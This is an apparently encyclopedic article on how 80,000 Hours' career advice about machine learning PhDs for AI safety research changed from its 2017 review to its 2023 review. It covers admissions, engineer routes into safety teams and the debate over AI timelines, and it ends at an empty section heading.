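# 80,000 Hours on machine learning PhDs: its career review and how its advice changed

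## The 2017 review of machine learning PhDs

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that researches careers and advises people who want to do good with theirs. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and gives one-to-one advice. It is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

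80,000 Hours publishes career reviews, each of which assesses how much good someone can do in a particular career, its drawbacks, how to get in and whom it suits. In one of these, *Machine Learning PhDs* by Richard Batty, published on 19 June 2017, the organisation endorsed a doctorate in machine learning, partly as preparation for research on AI safety. Its advice has since changed. In *AI safety technical research*, its current review of that field, it encourages strong software engineers to apply for some research jobs right away, though it still sees a top machine learning PhD as a path to leading research.

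In machine learning, people write rules by which software learns from experience, rather than telling a computer what to do step by step as in ordinary programming. A PhD in the subject teaches people to design and build such systems. 80,000 Hours says it usually takes five or six years in the US, where students take classes for the first two years and then do research. In the UK it is usually four years of research alone, often after a master's degree. Students write a dissertation, either one long study of a topic or, more often in the US, a collection of related papers.

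Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously. Much of it concerns how to get a system to do what people want rather than follow their instructions literally. Writing for 80,000 Hours in about 2017, Robert Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked on making AI safe, and put global spending for 2017 at $9 million. He also thought the field was shorter of researchers than of money, which helps explain why a careers organisation took such an interest in training them.

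80,000 Hours had first reviewed this path in December 2015. In *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), it called a PhD "a natural next step" that people could sometimes skip. For technical work, it looked for people who were in, or could realistically do well in, a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics.

### The case for the degree

Batty relied mostly on conversations with people who had taken the degree or were taking it, including research scientists at DeepMind, the co-founder of a robotics startup and students in top departments. The other main source was one professor's online guide to computer science PhDs. 80,000 Hours rightly labels the result "Based on a shallow investigation". Everyone Batty listed had a PhD or was working towards one, and such people know more about what the degree is like than about what happens to those who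 don't do one.

The review gives five reasons for doing the degree, starting with the importance of the technology. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and machine learning was improving at driving, translation and speech recognition. 80,000 Hours argued that if progress continued, software might eventually outdo people at most tasks and transform society for good or ill, and that few people yet had the skills to understand the technology.

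The review relied mostly on the second reason, the chance to influence how AI develops. This was 80,000 Hours' highest-scoring problem area, so it thought working on it was the best option for people with machine learning PhDs, unless they disagreed with the ranking or already had significant experience in another pressing area. Graduates could go into technical safety research, where it saw a shortage of skilled people, or into AI policy, where the degree would give them technical background and credibility with colleagues. The review said a PhD "can be excellent preparation" for safety research, but referred readers to a separate article on whether anyone needs one.

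Graduates could also apply machine learning to other social problems. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University, for instance, had developed a system that identifies hospital patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening does. 80,000 Hours also mentioned predicting dengue outbreaks, using satellite images to find the right villages for cash transfers, and working out which plant proteins would make the best meat substitutes. It added that such work requires understanding the problem as well as the method. A fourth attraction was that the work is intellectually demanding and lets students choose what they study and when.

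The remaining reason was that a graduate who did not end up in research could take a well-paid industry job and donate part of the salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. 80,000 Hours put the median total compensation of a machine learning engineer at $150,000, based on June 2017 figures from the salary website Paysa. The 25th percentile was $117,000, the 75th $192,000 and the 90th $240,000. It also mentioned startups and quantitative hedge funds as options. The organisation suggested earning to give only as a temporary or backup plan, because it expected the other uses of the degree to do more good.

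These pay figures are weak support for doing a PhD because, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, they include engineers with only a bachelor's or master's degree. It expected people with doctorates to earn towards the top of the range, but gave no data on the difference. The table shows what people with machine learning skills could earn in 2017, but not whether four to six more years of study increased their pay.

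80,000 Hours also listed three downsides. First, PhDs are notoriously hard on mental health, often because students feel isolated or struggle to adapt to so much autonomy. Second, a PhD takes a long time and the pay is low. 80,000 Hours warned that someone who drops out loses most of the value, which makes the degree riskier than options that bring benefits sooner. Third, the field might become much more competitive. About 700 people had recently signed up for MIT's introductory machine learning course, and the lecturer set preliminary homework to reduce the number. If the technology failed to live up to the hype, there might also be fewer jobs.

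The second downside looks odd from 2026 because it considers only how the time a PhD takes affects the student personally, through years of low pay and a risk of leaving with nothing. It leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might arrive before the student graduates. The forecasts circulating at 80,000 Hours probably explain this omission. Wiblin, citing surveys of computer scientists, gave perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. On those numbers, someone who started a PhD in 2017 would almost certainly finish years before human-level AI arrived.

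*Ten new 80,000 Hours articles made for the effective altruist community* (2017), a September post, promoted an article on learning machine learning. A commenter objected that the article ignored a possible harm, which is that people who enter the field may speed up the development of powerful AI. If faster development is bad on balance, that could outweigh the benefit of having more altruistic researchers. The PhD review also omits this harm, and the downsides it lists all concern the student or the job market. The objection applies more strongly to someone who takes the well-paid fallback than to someone who goes straight into safety research.

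### Testing fit and getting in

Doing well in classes is poor evidence that someone will do well in research. A researcher has to be comfortable working alone with little feedback, and concentrating on one narrow topic for several years. 80,000 Hours thought people could hardly know whether this suited them without trying it, and listed ways to try, in order of how much time they take:

1. Talk to a few people who are doing machine learning PhDs.
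2. Take an online course or a university class in machine learning.
3. Enter online competitions.
4. Work through further courses and textbooks.
5. Read research papers and try to replicate their results.
6. Do a summer research internship.
7. Do a master's degree that includes research projects.

The order is sensible because a person who hates the online course has lost a few weeks rather than a few years. Courses mostly test whether someone can learn the material. Replication is the first step that resembles the job, because the person has to get an experiment working without set exercises. The internship and the master's also produce the research record that admissions committees want.

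80,000 Hours also suggested questions that might lead a reader to choose another path. Someone who does not want to be a researcher, or who lacks a good chance of succeeding in academia or at a top company, might do better in data science, software engineering, quantitative trading or their own startup. An economics PhD might suit someone who dislikes programming, has a background in economics, or cares more about AI policy, global poverty or research into which global problems deserve priority. 80,000 Hours thought a computer science PhD outside machine learning was usually worse than one in it, but that statistics departments were worth applying to if they did machine learning work.

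The machine learning review doesn't quantify "a good chance of making it", but 80,000 Hours' *Computer Science PhD*, which covers the broader degree, gives some figures. Drawing on a 2014 survey of North American computing departments, it reported that fewer than 10% of new computer science PhDs got tenure-track jobs, and that only around half went straight into a research position of any kind, in academia or industry. 80,000 Hours doubted that the degree was worth it for the bottom half of candidates, and recommended it especially to those who expected to be in the top 30%. Machine learning graduates in 2017 may well have had better odds, given the demand for them.

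According to 80,000 Hours, admission depends almost entirely on showing that one can do good research. Applicants need a quantitative background, including at least probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra. They often also need a master's degree in the UK and the rest of Europe, but often don't in the US, Canada and Australia. 80,000 Hours advised applicants to get research experience early, by working with an academic at their own university or over a summer, and ideally to have one or two publications before finishing their degree. An unpublished paper still helps, and 80,000 Hours considered completing a paper important enough to justify delaying graduation.

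Strong letters of recommendation come next. Ideally, they are written by active researchers whom the admissions committee knows, and focus on research potential rather than performance in class. Applicants also need a personal statement that emphasises their research, and proof that they can program, unless they plan purely theoretical work. Grades matter much less. The organisation suggested a US grade-point average of about 3.6, or a first or high upper second from a British university. Above a 3.6, extra research experience helps more than higher grades. On the GRE, the standardised test for US graduate schools, it suggested the 90th percentile overall and around 165 or more on the quantitative part. It called these rough aims rather than cut-offs, and expected standards to rise because many departments had just had record numbers of applications.

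80,000 Hours told applicants choosing a programme to look beyond the university's name to the research group, and to ask whether the group consistently got papers into the top machine learning conferences. The adviser matters just as much, because they are the student's main mentor. Applicants should ask current students whether they are happy with the adviser, and check that the adviser's interests match their own. They should consider the adviser's fame only after that. Well-known professors often have better funding and connections, but they can be too busy to comment on a student's work, so an up-and-coming junior professor may be the better choice. Some universities allow two advisers, which avoids this problem.

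80,000 Hours also advised applicants to ask whether an adviser plans to move and whether funding is guaranteed. An adviser's move to another university midway can be "catastrophic", since the student may not find anyone else with the right expertise. Applicants should find out how much teaching the department requires, sit in on lab meetings if they can, and pick somewhere they would be happy to live. For people who want to work on AI safety, the organisation recommended a university with a safety research group, where they could start on the subject during the PhD and get to know others in the field.

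80,000 Hours favoured PhDs in deep learning (the technique behind AlphaGo) and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. It guessed that reinforcement learning programmes might be easier to enter because deep learning was getting so much of the attention. It considered skill in the underlying methods more important than the particular application, such as vision or speech.

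### Who needs a PhD

Most of the later change in the organisation's advice concerns a short passage about jobs. For machine learning research positions in academia or industry, 80,000 Hours told readers that "you'll need a PhD". It considered a master's degree sufficient for most other industry jobs, even at firms like Google. In jobs that are not pure research, it wrote, a doctorate "isn't an advantage and probably isn't worth the time cost". It made an exception only for founders of startups that develop cutting-edge techniques, who might find a PhD helpful.

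The advice on ordinary industry jobs fits 80,000 Hours' earlier *Computer Science PhD*, which suggested that people who want to work in industry should probably enter it directly, since so many of those who went into industry after a doctorate did not get research posts.

The claim about research jobs is less well supported. Conversations with people who have PhDs can show that the degree leads to research jobs at universities and companies, but not that it is the only way to get them. The claim was also stricter than the organisation's other advice. The 2015 review had allowed that some people could skip the PhD. At about the time of Batty's review, Wiblin suggested technical safety research to people capable of completing a PhD at a top-20 programme, and added that they did not need to have such a background. His advice and the 2017 claim are compatible only if employers required a PhD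 even from people who had the ability to complete one. The difference mattered a good deal for safety research, because most of the jobs were at universities and companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. A reader who took the 2017 passage literally would have concluded that they needed a PhD to get one of these jobs.

The review also divided jobs into research and everything else, which left little room for people who build and run experiments at an AI lab without choosing the research questions. It now touches on them when it discusses time as a downside of the PhD. There it says that people may be able to skip the PhD and get a less senior industry position within a year, and it mentions interviews with two people who dropped out of their PhDs and quickly found machine learning engineering jobs. This remark was almost certainly not in Batty's original text, because 80,000 Hours published its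 interview with two such engineers on 2 November 2018, more than sixteen months after the review. The organisation added the remark without revising the passage on research positions, and both were still on the page in August 2026.

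## Engineers without PhDs, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, 80,000 Hours published two podcast interviews that could have led a listener to opposite conclusions about doing a PhD. In March, Jan Leike, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained how to get into AI safety research by way of a PhD. In November, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI explained how they had entered the field after leaving their PhDs. Their story is hard to reconcile with the organisation's 2017 statement that research jobs need a PhD, though it contradicts less of that statement than 80,000 Hours' write-up of the interview suggests.

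### Leike's academic route

In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike told listeners to study computer science and mathematics and pick the harder courses. Like the 2017 review, he advised them to publish before applying for a PhD and to value a supervisor's attention over the supervisor's fame. He also said they should read the papers of the people they hoped to meet, go to the main machine learning conferences, and then apply to a lab. He had more or less followed this advice himself, studying mathematics and computer science in Germany, doing a machine learning PhD in Australia and spending about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind.

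Leike said a PhD was "usually the requirement" for researchers, but that what mattered was the skills people pick up while doing one. He didn't think that taking courses and reading papers online, which anyone could do, taught people to do research. In his experience, people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed, and many rushed into safety before building up their skills. His own team, the safety team at DeepMind, wanted to hire more people with machine learning PhDs or equivalent experience, but too few of them were interested in safety.

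Leike had already allowed exceptions to the need for a PhD in March. Google Brain ran a residency that gave people similar research experience, and some students left their PhDs midway to join industry labs. Research engineers didn't strictly need the degree, as long as they were very good at coding and understood machine learning. At DeepMind, they built the models and got them working, which left the scientists more time for conceptual questions. Leike didn't say how quickly someone could become a research engineer.

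Leike also disagreed with Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, about how people should test their fit for research. On an earlier episode, Amodei had suggested implementing models from recent papers to see how fast they could do it and whether they enjoyed it. Leike cared more about whether someone gets obsessed with questions nobody can answer and can explain new ideas clearly. Different people would probably do well on the two tests. Amodei's is close to a research engineer's daily work, and Ziegler got his job by spending six weeks implementing models from papers.

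### Two people who left their PhDs

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a machine learning PhD although he had almost no experience in the field, and he went on leave after two weeks. He explained in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018) that he had a lot of catching up to do and, more importantly, no vision of his own for safety research that would make a real difference. He had also just had a medical scare, a false alarm, after running his genetic data through an online service.

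Ziegler took a couple of months off and decided to try research engineering because he liked building things. He asked Amodei for advice. Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler did this full time with a housemate for about six weeks, sometimes for 12 hours a day.

Olsson's guide to accompany the interview, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), describes those six weeks in detail. Ziegler and his housemate got through 20 to 30 of the papers, taking about an hour and a half to read each one and half an hour to discuss it. The more important part was coding a handful of standard algorithms, some of which estimate how much reward each action will bring, while others adjust the program's behaviour directly. They worked on each algorithm for two to ten days, trying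 it first on very easy tasks and then on harder ones, up to Atari games such as Breakout.

They tried to match the scores of OpenAI's published version of one algorithm, and came close. They lost a week to a bug caused by an outdated function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. They also found that small details of how OpenAI's version processed the game's images affected the score more than some mistakes in their own code. Olsson pointed out that papers often leave out details like these, so people mostly learn about them by trying to reproduce a result and failing.

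OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, offered Ziegler jobs. He chose OpenAI, and in May 2018 became the first research engineer on its safety team. He admitted that his knowledge was still "pretty shaky" after the six weeks, and that he had glossed over some of the basics in his interviews.

Olsson, who had also studied at MIT, stayed in her PhD longer, spending three years on computational neuroscience at New York University. She found the work solitary and the feedback slow. In the spring of 2016 she asked Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI whom she knew slightly, if he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project for her afternoons and evenings, then hired her as a software engineer. By 2018 she was at Google Brain, working on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that an AI system mislabels them.

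### What Olsson's guide asked for

80,000 Hours told software engineers they might be ready to apply for some safety jobs straight away. They needed a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or comparable experience, the skill to pass a Google software engineering interview, an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI's safety team, MIRI and a small organisation called Ought were advertising jobs that didn't require machine learning experience.

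Other jobs, including those at DeepMind, did require it. Olsson expected candidates for these jobs to need at least 200 hours (five weeks of full-time work) of focused practice in implementing and debugging algorithms, once they knew the basics. Ziegler must have done more, since six weeks at 40 hours is 240 hours and he often worked longer days. Even so, a few months of preparation is much shorter than a PhD.

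Olsson advised readers to choose a field that interested a particular lab and reimplement the field's main algorithms. Before starting, they should send their plan to the team at the lab, so that someone there could tell them which parts to drop. She told them not to bother with long reading lists, original research or even safety topics at this stage. She thought the most common way to fail was to try to "get good at ML" in general, read a great deal and end up prepared for no particular job.

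### Why safety teams wanted engineers

Olsson argued that AI safety was really several fields at different stages. Some questions were so open that nobody yet agreed on how to study them, and hiring software engineers wouldn't help. Others already had accepted methods and needed people to apply them. She put adversarial examples in this group, and thought that someone who knew TensorFlow and could follow the papers could contribute without a doctorate. Ziegler's team needed even more ordinary programming, such as building a website to collect human judgements for training AI systems, and tools for managing experiments.

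Ziegler also thought the jobs of scientist and engineer were much alike. He guessed that "maybe 75%" of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: implementing models, running experiments, fixing bugs and seeing what works. Scientists also had to keep up with the literature and come up with new directions. The 75% is one engineer's impression after about four months on one team, so the exact figure isn't reliable. Scientists and engineers also aren't interchangeable, because the remaining quarter includes deciding what to work on. Olsson said she couldn't yet choose a research direction and lead it on her own, though she was working on it.

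Ziegler's better argument was that his arrival gave two of OpenAI's scientists more time to think about how their proposals for making AI safe should work. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had been doing much of the implementation themselves until he took it over. He believed that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have been one engineer short for at least the next half year. If he was right, an engineer with no research agenda could add to the research on a very small team, both by running experiments and by taking implementation work off the scientists.

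Olsson and Ziegler both said they were learning more at work than they would have in a PhD. Olsson had more basis for the comparison, since she had spent three years in a PhD, although in a different subject, while Ziegler had spent only two weeks in his.

Olsson recommended a PhD to people who wanted to work for years under a mentor with excellent research judgement, and suggested a one-year residency to those who thought a year would be enough. Ziegler said he would consider going back for a PhD if he had research questions of his own that suited academia. Both thought engineering could be good preparation for a PhD, although the interview's title presents the two as alternatives.

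### How many people could do the same?

Wiblin and Harris introduced the episode by saying that both guests thought other people could follow Ziegler's path, and that Ziegler thought it might be possible for many. Ziegler was more cautious in the interview. When Wiblin asked whether others could make the move as quickly, he replied that it was hard to say and that he didn't think many people had tried. He said he had been in an unusually good position, with a housemate to work with and the money to take the time off, and that he expected most people to take somewhat longer.

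Olsson was bolder, going "out on a limb" to say that most software developers could move into jobs like theirs. She thought machine learning was frustrating but not that hard, and that the main obstacle was finding time to retrain. This is hard to reconcile with her own guide, since many working developers would fail a Google interview. She may have meant that most could learn the work, rather than that most could get one of these jobs. There weren't many such jobs, and Ziegler's team had only about six people. It was growing rapidly for its size, with one engineer joining a fortnight before the interview and another the week after.

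She also stressed that she had been lucky. OpenAI happened to be hiring people like her when she decided to leave New York University, and might not have been in another year. Her claim that the path was shorter than people thought applied only to 2018 and to the safety problems that were ready for engineers.

The interview describes some good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team and quickly found machine learning too much of a pain to want to continue. Wiblin mentioned Christiano's suggestion that people test themselves by implementing a model from a paper within a set number of hours. Ziegler needed two days to get a simple version of an algorithm working and over a week to tune one properly, and Olsson remembered an OpenAI engineer who took a month. She warned that someone who is slow at this may still be good at it, and that a few weekends wouldn't tell them much.

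Ziegler and Olsson both had MIT degrees and research experience, both had won places on PhD programmes, and both could ask someone senior at OpenAI for help. Their success shows that someone who can get into a good PhD programme doesn't always have to finish it, as Wiblin had suggested in about 2017. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary developers, and nobody in the interview knew how many people had tried the same thing and failed. The 2017 claim was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, about research teams as a whole. But neither Ziegler nor Olsson had taken a job as a research scientist, so the claim could still have been true of the positions that Batty probably had in mind.

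### The demand for engineers by 2021

In a note added to the guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that the need for software engineers in AI safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and that people could enter the field knowing less about safety than the guide implied. It referred readers to a post by Andy Jones, who worked at the AI company Anthropic.

Jones had written in November 2021 that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Safety research had come to need more engineering after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The language model did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks, and safety researchers realised they could look for the problems of future systems in an existing one. The experiments required hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety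 had learned to handle projects of that size.

Jones advised people to apply to a safety lab immediately if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one, and if they also had thoughtful views about AI and the future. Jones liked this coding test because it closely resembled what engineers at Anthropic did every day. Jones thought that after a few months of full-time study, someone who already knew the necessary mathematics would no longer be held back mainly by a lack of machine learning knowledge.

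This partly supports Olsson. The demand she described had grown, and the line between the two jobs had blurred further. Anthropic made no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. But Jones's account also undercuts hers, because Jones wanted only a minority of developers. One reader asked how there could be a shortage when so many software engineers attend effective altruism meetups. Jones answered that many lacked the right experience and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" ones. Another reader complained that "great" was too vague to be useful. Jones replied that engineers in the field had tried to define it more exactly but found that they lost sight of what they were looking for.

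Jones was recruiting for Anthropic and so had a reason to encourage applicants, but was also in a good position to know whether the company would hire engineers without PhDs.

### The main review still favoured a PhD

80,000 Hours' general advice on AI safety careers reflected almost none of this. *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018), published a few weeks before the Olsson and Ziegler interview, listed technical safety research among ten "priority paths". On 23 November 2021, the same day as Jones's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours shared its then-current review of the path on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

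Todd (2021), *AI Safety researcher career review*, still lists a machine learning PhD "at a good school" as the usual first step. It says people can enter the field without one, which is softer than the 2017 wording, but adds that academic centres and DeepMind would probably require the degree for research roles, and that these made up a large share of the best positions. It tells readers to judge their fit by asking whether they could get into one of the top five graduate schools for machine learning. In 2015 the organisation had set the bar at the top 20. The 2021 review called admission to a top-five school a good test rather than a requirement, but a capable engineer could easily have read the question and given up.

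The review said that people who preferred engineering didn't need a PhD and could take a master's or train in industry instead. It also suggested that engineers from large technology companies might be able to retrain for research. But it assumed that readers were aiming to become research leads, and presented engineering as a good alternative for those who didn't want to be research scientists. It noted that engineers would have less say over the research goals, although those who cared about safety would do better work and help shift a lab's culture. Recommending a PhD is reasonable for readers who want to lead research, because they need to learn how to choose good questions, the skill Olsson said she was missing.

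The examples fit the advice poorly, because none of the three people Todd profiled on the path had finished a PhD. Two were Olsson and Ziegler, and Todd repeated the 2018 claim that Ziegler thought his route might be possible for "many others" but left out Ziegler's doubts. The third, Chris Olah, had no undergraduate degree and had got an internship at Google Brain after doing machine learning research independently. His case fits the PhD advice worst, because he got in through research rather than engineering. 80,000 Hours also said it had advised more than 100 people on this path, several of whom now worked at leading institutions. It didn't say how many of those had PhDs, which would have been better evidence than three success stories.

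The review was a little older than Todd's post. 80,000 Hours had put it on its site by October 2021, so it couldn't have reflected Jones's argument. Parts of it must date from 2021, because they mention Olsson's move to Anthropic, which was founded that year. The sentence about the PhD may be older.

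## The 2023 review: the answer depends on the role

In July 2023 80,000 Hours replaced the review that Todd had shared with *AI safety technical research*, by Benjamin Hilton. Hilton no longer presented a machine learning PhD as the usual first step. Instead, he gave different advice depending on what readers could already do:

- Strong software engineers could apply for jobs as research contributors "right now", even without a background in machine learning, though it would help.
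- People who could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD would be on track to become research leads.
- People with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science would probably suit theoretical research.

Research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors mainly carry out the research. Hilton also distinguished empirical research, which involves experimenting on existing AI systems, from theoretical research, which uses mathematics and argument to work out what would make future systems safe. He treated contributing as a career in its own right, whereas the 2021 review assumed that readers aimed to lead.

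Hilton didn't make any of these jobs sound easy to get. A shortage of managers limited hiring, and some people might need several years to build their skills. Others had moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but he called them exceptionally talented.

### Where the roles came from

Hilton based much of the review on Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to do what people intend. Rogers-Smith had copied almost all of his list of roles from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers. Shah, who was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, also reviewed Hilton's draft. The three documents therefore agree largely because they share a source.

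The list separates leads from contributors mainly because people with PhDs tended to fill the lead roles. DeepMind required a PhD for its research scientists but not for its research engineers, although engineers could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and colleagues that it was worthwhile. Other organisations had no such rule, but most of the people who chose and led projects there had PhDs. Rogers-Smith's guide attributes this to PhDs teaching research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. But in April 2022, at least ten people without PhDs were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding. The guide adds that several of them might have done much better work five years later if they had taken the degree.

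Most leads have PhDs, but that doesn't prove that the PhD made them leads. DeepMind's hiring rule would produce some of this pattern by itself, and so would a tendency among talented researchers to go to graduate school. People argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* (2022). Shah was about 95% confident that a PhD at Berkeley improves a new graduate's research taste, meaning their judgement of which questions are worth pursuing, but he said he wasn't very familiar with other universities. He was also estimating only whether a PhD improves taste at all. Someone who wants to lead research needs to know whether five years in a PhD would improve their judgement more than five years at an AI company. Another commenter thought people could learn most of the skills elsewhere "with less suffering", and advised against a PhD by default.

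Rogers-Smith called a PhD the default path for research leads. He thought that having a great researcher as a mentor and a good place to practise mattered most, and that people found these most often in a PhD but sometimes in industry. A research engineer could gradually move towards leading projects, but would have less time for research than a PhD student. He also noticed that the roles of researcher and engineer were becoming less distinct at Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies gave less weight to a PhD as a signal of ability, and their research depended more on engineering larger systems than on finding new directions.

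### The fit tests

For empirical contributors, Hilton quoted a rough test from DeepMind, which didn't include a degree. DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing people who shared its interests and could "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours". Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work.

Hilton also repeated Jones's test of adding a feature to a major machine learning library, but left out Rogers-Smith's warning that someone who failed it might still become good enough. Jones was describing a person Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in the first week. Rogers-Smith also quoted a staff member at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who thought that anyone able to program a transformer, the design behind large language models, should probably be talking to Redwood already. People who pass these tests can expect a conversation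 or an interview, but not necessarily a job offer.

For research leads, Hilton used admission to a PhD as the test. He thought a top-20 machine learning programme would probably expect something like two publications:

- a workshop paper as first author (workshops are smaller meetings, usually with a lower bar than the main conference)
- a paper as third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML.

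Standards had evidently risen since 2017, when Batty considered even an unpublished paper useful. Rogers-Smith, who gave the same figures before Hilton, called them very rough and said top-10 programmes required more. Hilton's summary mentions the top 10, so a reader who only just meets his publication test may be further from becoming a lead than the summary suggests.

Hilton warned that getting these publications takes a fair bit of luck, and that many applicants may need to spend a year or two as a research assistant first. Including a PhD of four to six years, they could be five to eight years from finishing. He recommended an internship in a machine learning research group or a research-heavy master's degree, since most machine learning master's degrees prepare people for industry. He also suggested writing to PhD students and postdocs, who may answer more readily than professors. Publishing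 could be harder and mentoring more limited in AI safety internships, so some people who want to do safety research might do better to start with another subject.

Theorists could ask themselves whether they would have got into a top-10 PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had planned their undergraduate years around it. They didn't necessarily need to have done the PhD. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit and one of the few places that hired theoretical contributors, was open to people with no research background. It looked for four things:

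1. Creativity, such as having ideas for solving open problems in the field.
2. Experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or making concepts mathematically precise.
3. Broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science.
4. Having thought a lot about alignment.

These are much harder to check at home than DeepMind's test, because none of them includes a number. Hilton suggested people could spend 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and the same amount of time trying to come up with new ideas about it. Rogers-Smith had proposed about 50 hours of each, but admitted he didn't really know how to test fit for theory. There were also few theory jobs. Hilton thought most theoretical contributors were probably in academia, many as PhD students, so for some theorists the PhD would itself be the contributor job.

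Hilton also thought the best test for many people would be a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety. This takes far more time than the conversations and online courses at the start of Batty's list, and it may involve helping to make AI more powerful, a harm left out of the 2017 review. Hilton called the risk of doing harm the path's most important downside after poor personal fit, and told readers to think carefully about working at leading AI companies.

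### Choosing between a PhD and a job

80,000 Hours advises readers deciding on a PhD to consider their long-term aim, the research topic, the mentorship on offer and how well they suit the work environment. For example, a software engineer could use these considerations to choose between a job offer from an AI company's safety team and a place on a machine learning PhD.

The case for a PhD is stronger for someone who wants to lead research than for someone who mainly wants to build and run experiments. The engineer hopes to lead a team one day but has never had to choose a research question. Hilton advises people who are unsure to try both kinds of work through a project, an internship or a research assistant job. The considerations so far slightly favour the PhD for this engineer.

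PhD students can easily become tied to a topic they have little confidence in, and Hilton thinks a PhD is probably better, other things being equal, if it includes work that seems useful for safety. This engineer's PhD place comes with funding for medical imaging, and nobody else in the department could supervise safety research. At the company, the engineer would test language models for deceptive behaviour, so the topic favours the job.

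Mentorship varies so much that a person might learn far more in industry than in a PhD, or far less. The engineer talks to the professor's students, as both Batty and Hilton advise, and finds out that the professor meets with each of them about once a month. A senior researcher at the company would review the engineer's work every week.

Finally, PhD students spend long periods working alone with very little feedback. Some people thrive on this, but the engineer likes having colleagues check code and seeing results quickly. Three of the four considerations favour the job, and taking it wouldn't rule out leading research later.

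The same engineer, with the same ambitions, could easily reach the opposite answer. The PhD would probably be better if the professor ran a safety group and met students weekly, while the company wanted someone to maintain its computers under a manager who did no research. Hilton's list is useful because it makes people compare the actual offers, but it gives no weights, so someone whose answers conflict still has to decide which matter most.

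Hilton also left out the question in Rogers-Smith's guide of whether the reader would feel a lot better making a lot more money. Rogers-Smith thought an engineer would probably make more than $100,000, and Hilton reported a median of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020. Pay could be the deciding factor for someone with a family to support.

Rogers-Smith suggested that people who can't decide do research for a while, apply for both PhDs and engineering jobs, and then compare the offers. Research experience looks good to companies as long as it isn't too theoretical and the person eventually does enough engineering. Engineering experience helps less with PhD applications, which depend on publications and references. An engineer can still apply for a PhD later, but may have to find time to publish first.

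### What stayed the same

80,000 Hours still favours a PhD for many of the people it most wants to recruit. Hilton wrote that the "vast majority" of research leads have one, called it "practically the default" for people who want to lead, and thought lead roles were probably higher-impact in general. He added that personal fit probably matters more than the type of role, and that the choice should depend little on AI timelines. Contributors can become leads, but he didn't say how many have, so it is hard to tell how likely an ambitious engineer without a PhD is to end up leading research.

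The 2017 review is still online, and Hilton's review links to it three times: once as more detailed but less up to date, once as "outdated compared to this career review", and once as further reading, without comment. The 2017 page had no such warning in August 2026. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours also listed it among the selected highlights of its archive on technical safety research. A reader who arrived from there or from a search engine would have had no way of knowing that the organisation considered it out of date, which a one-line note at the top would fix.

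80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have explained why its advice changed. Its announcement, *New career review AI safety technical research* (2023), is a lightly edited copy of the review, so the reasons have to be inferred from its pages and interviews. Rogers-Smith's guide is the clearest influence, because Hilton credits it by name and uses its roles and most of its tests. Hilton also cites the interview with Olsson and Ziegler, and the employers' tests he quotes measure what applicants can do rather than which degree they have. 80,000 Hours had noted the growing demand for engineers in 2022. It probably changed its advice because employers had shown that they would hire people without PhDs, rather than because it had come to think less of the degree.

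In August 2026, the section of Hilton's review on whether to do a PhD still had its 2023 wording, though other parts of the page had changed. The page used the new names of several organisations, often used "companies" in place of "labs", and linked to a podcast episode with Shah that Wiblin recorded in December 2025. It also dated its estimate of about 300 technical safety researchers to 2022 instead of presenting it as current.

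## Reactions and the dispute over AI timelines, 2023 to 2026

In 2017, 80,000 Hours treated the length of a PhD mainly as a drawback for the student. By early 2023 most estimates of when advanced AI would arrive had moved earlier, and some people considering a PhD worried that they would finish too late to be useful. Alex Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, told them in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* to think much harder about whether a particular PhD suited them than about forecasts. He wrote the post quickly and spoke only for himself, though he guessed that his colleagues mostly agreed.

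### Lawsen's calculation

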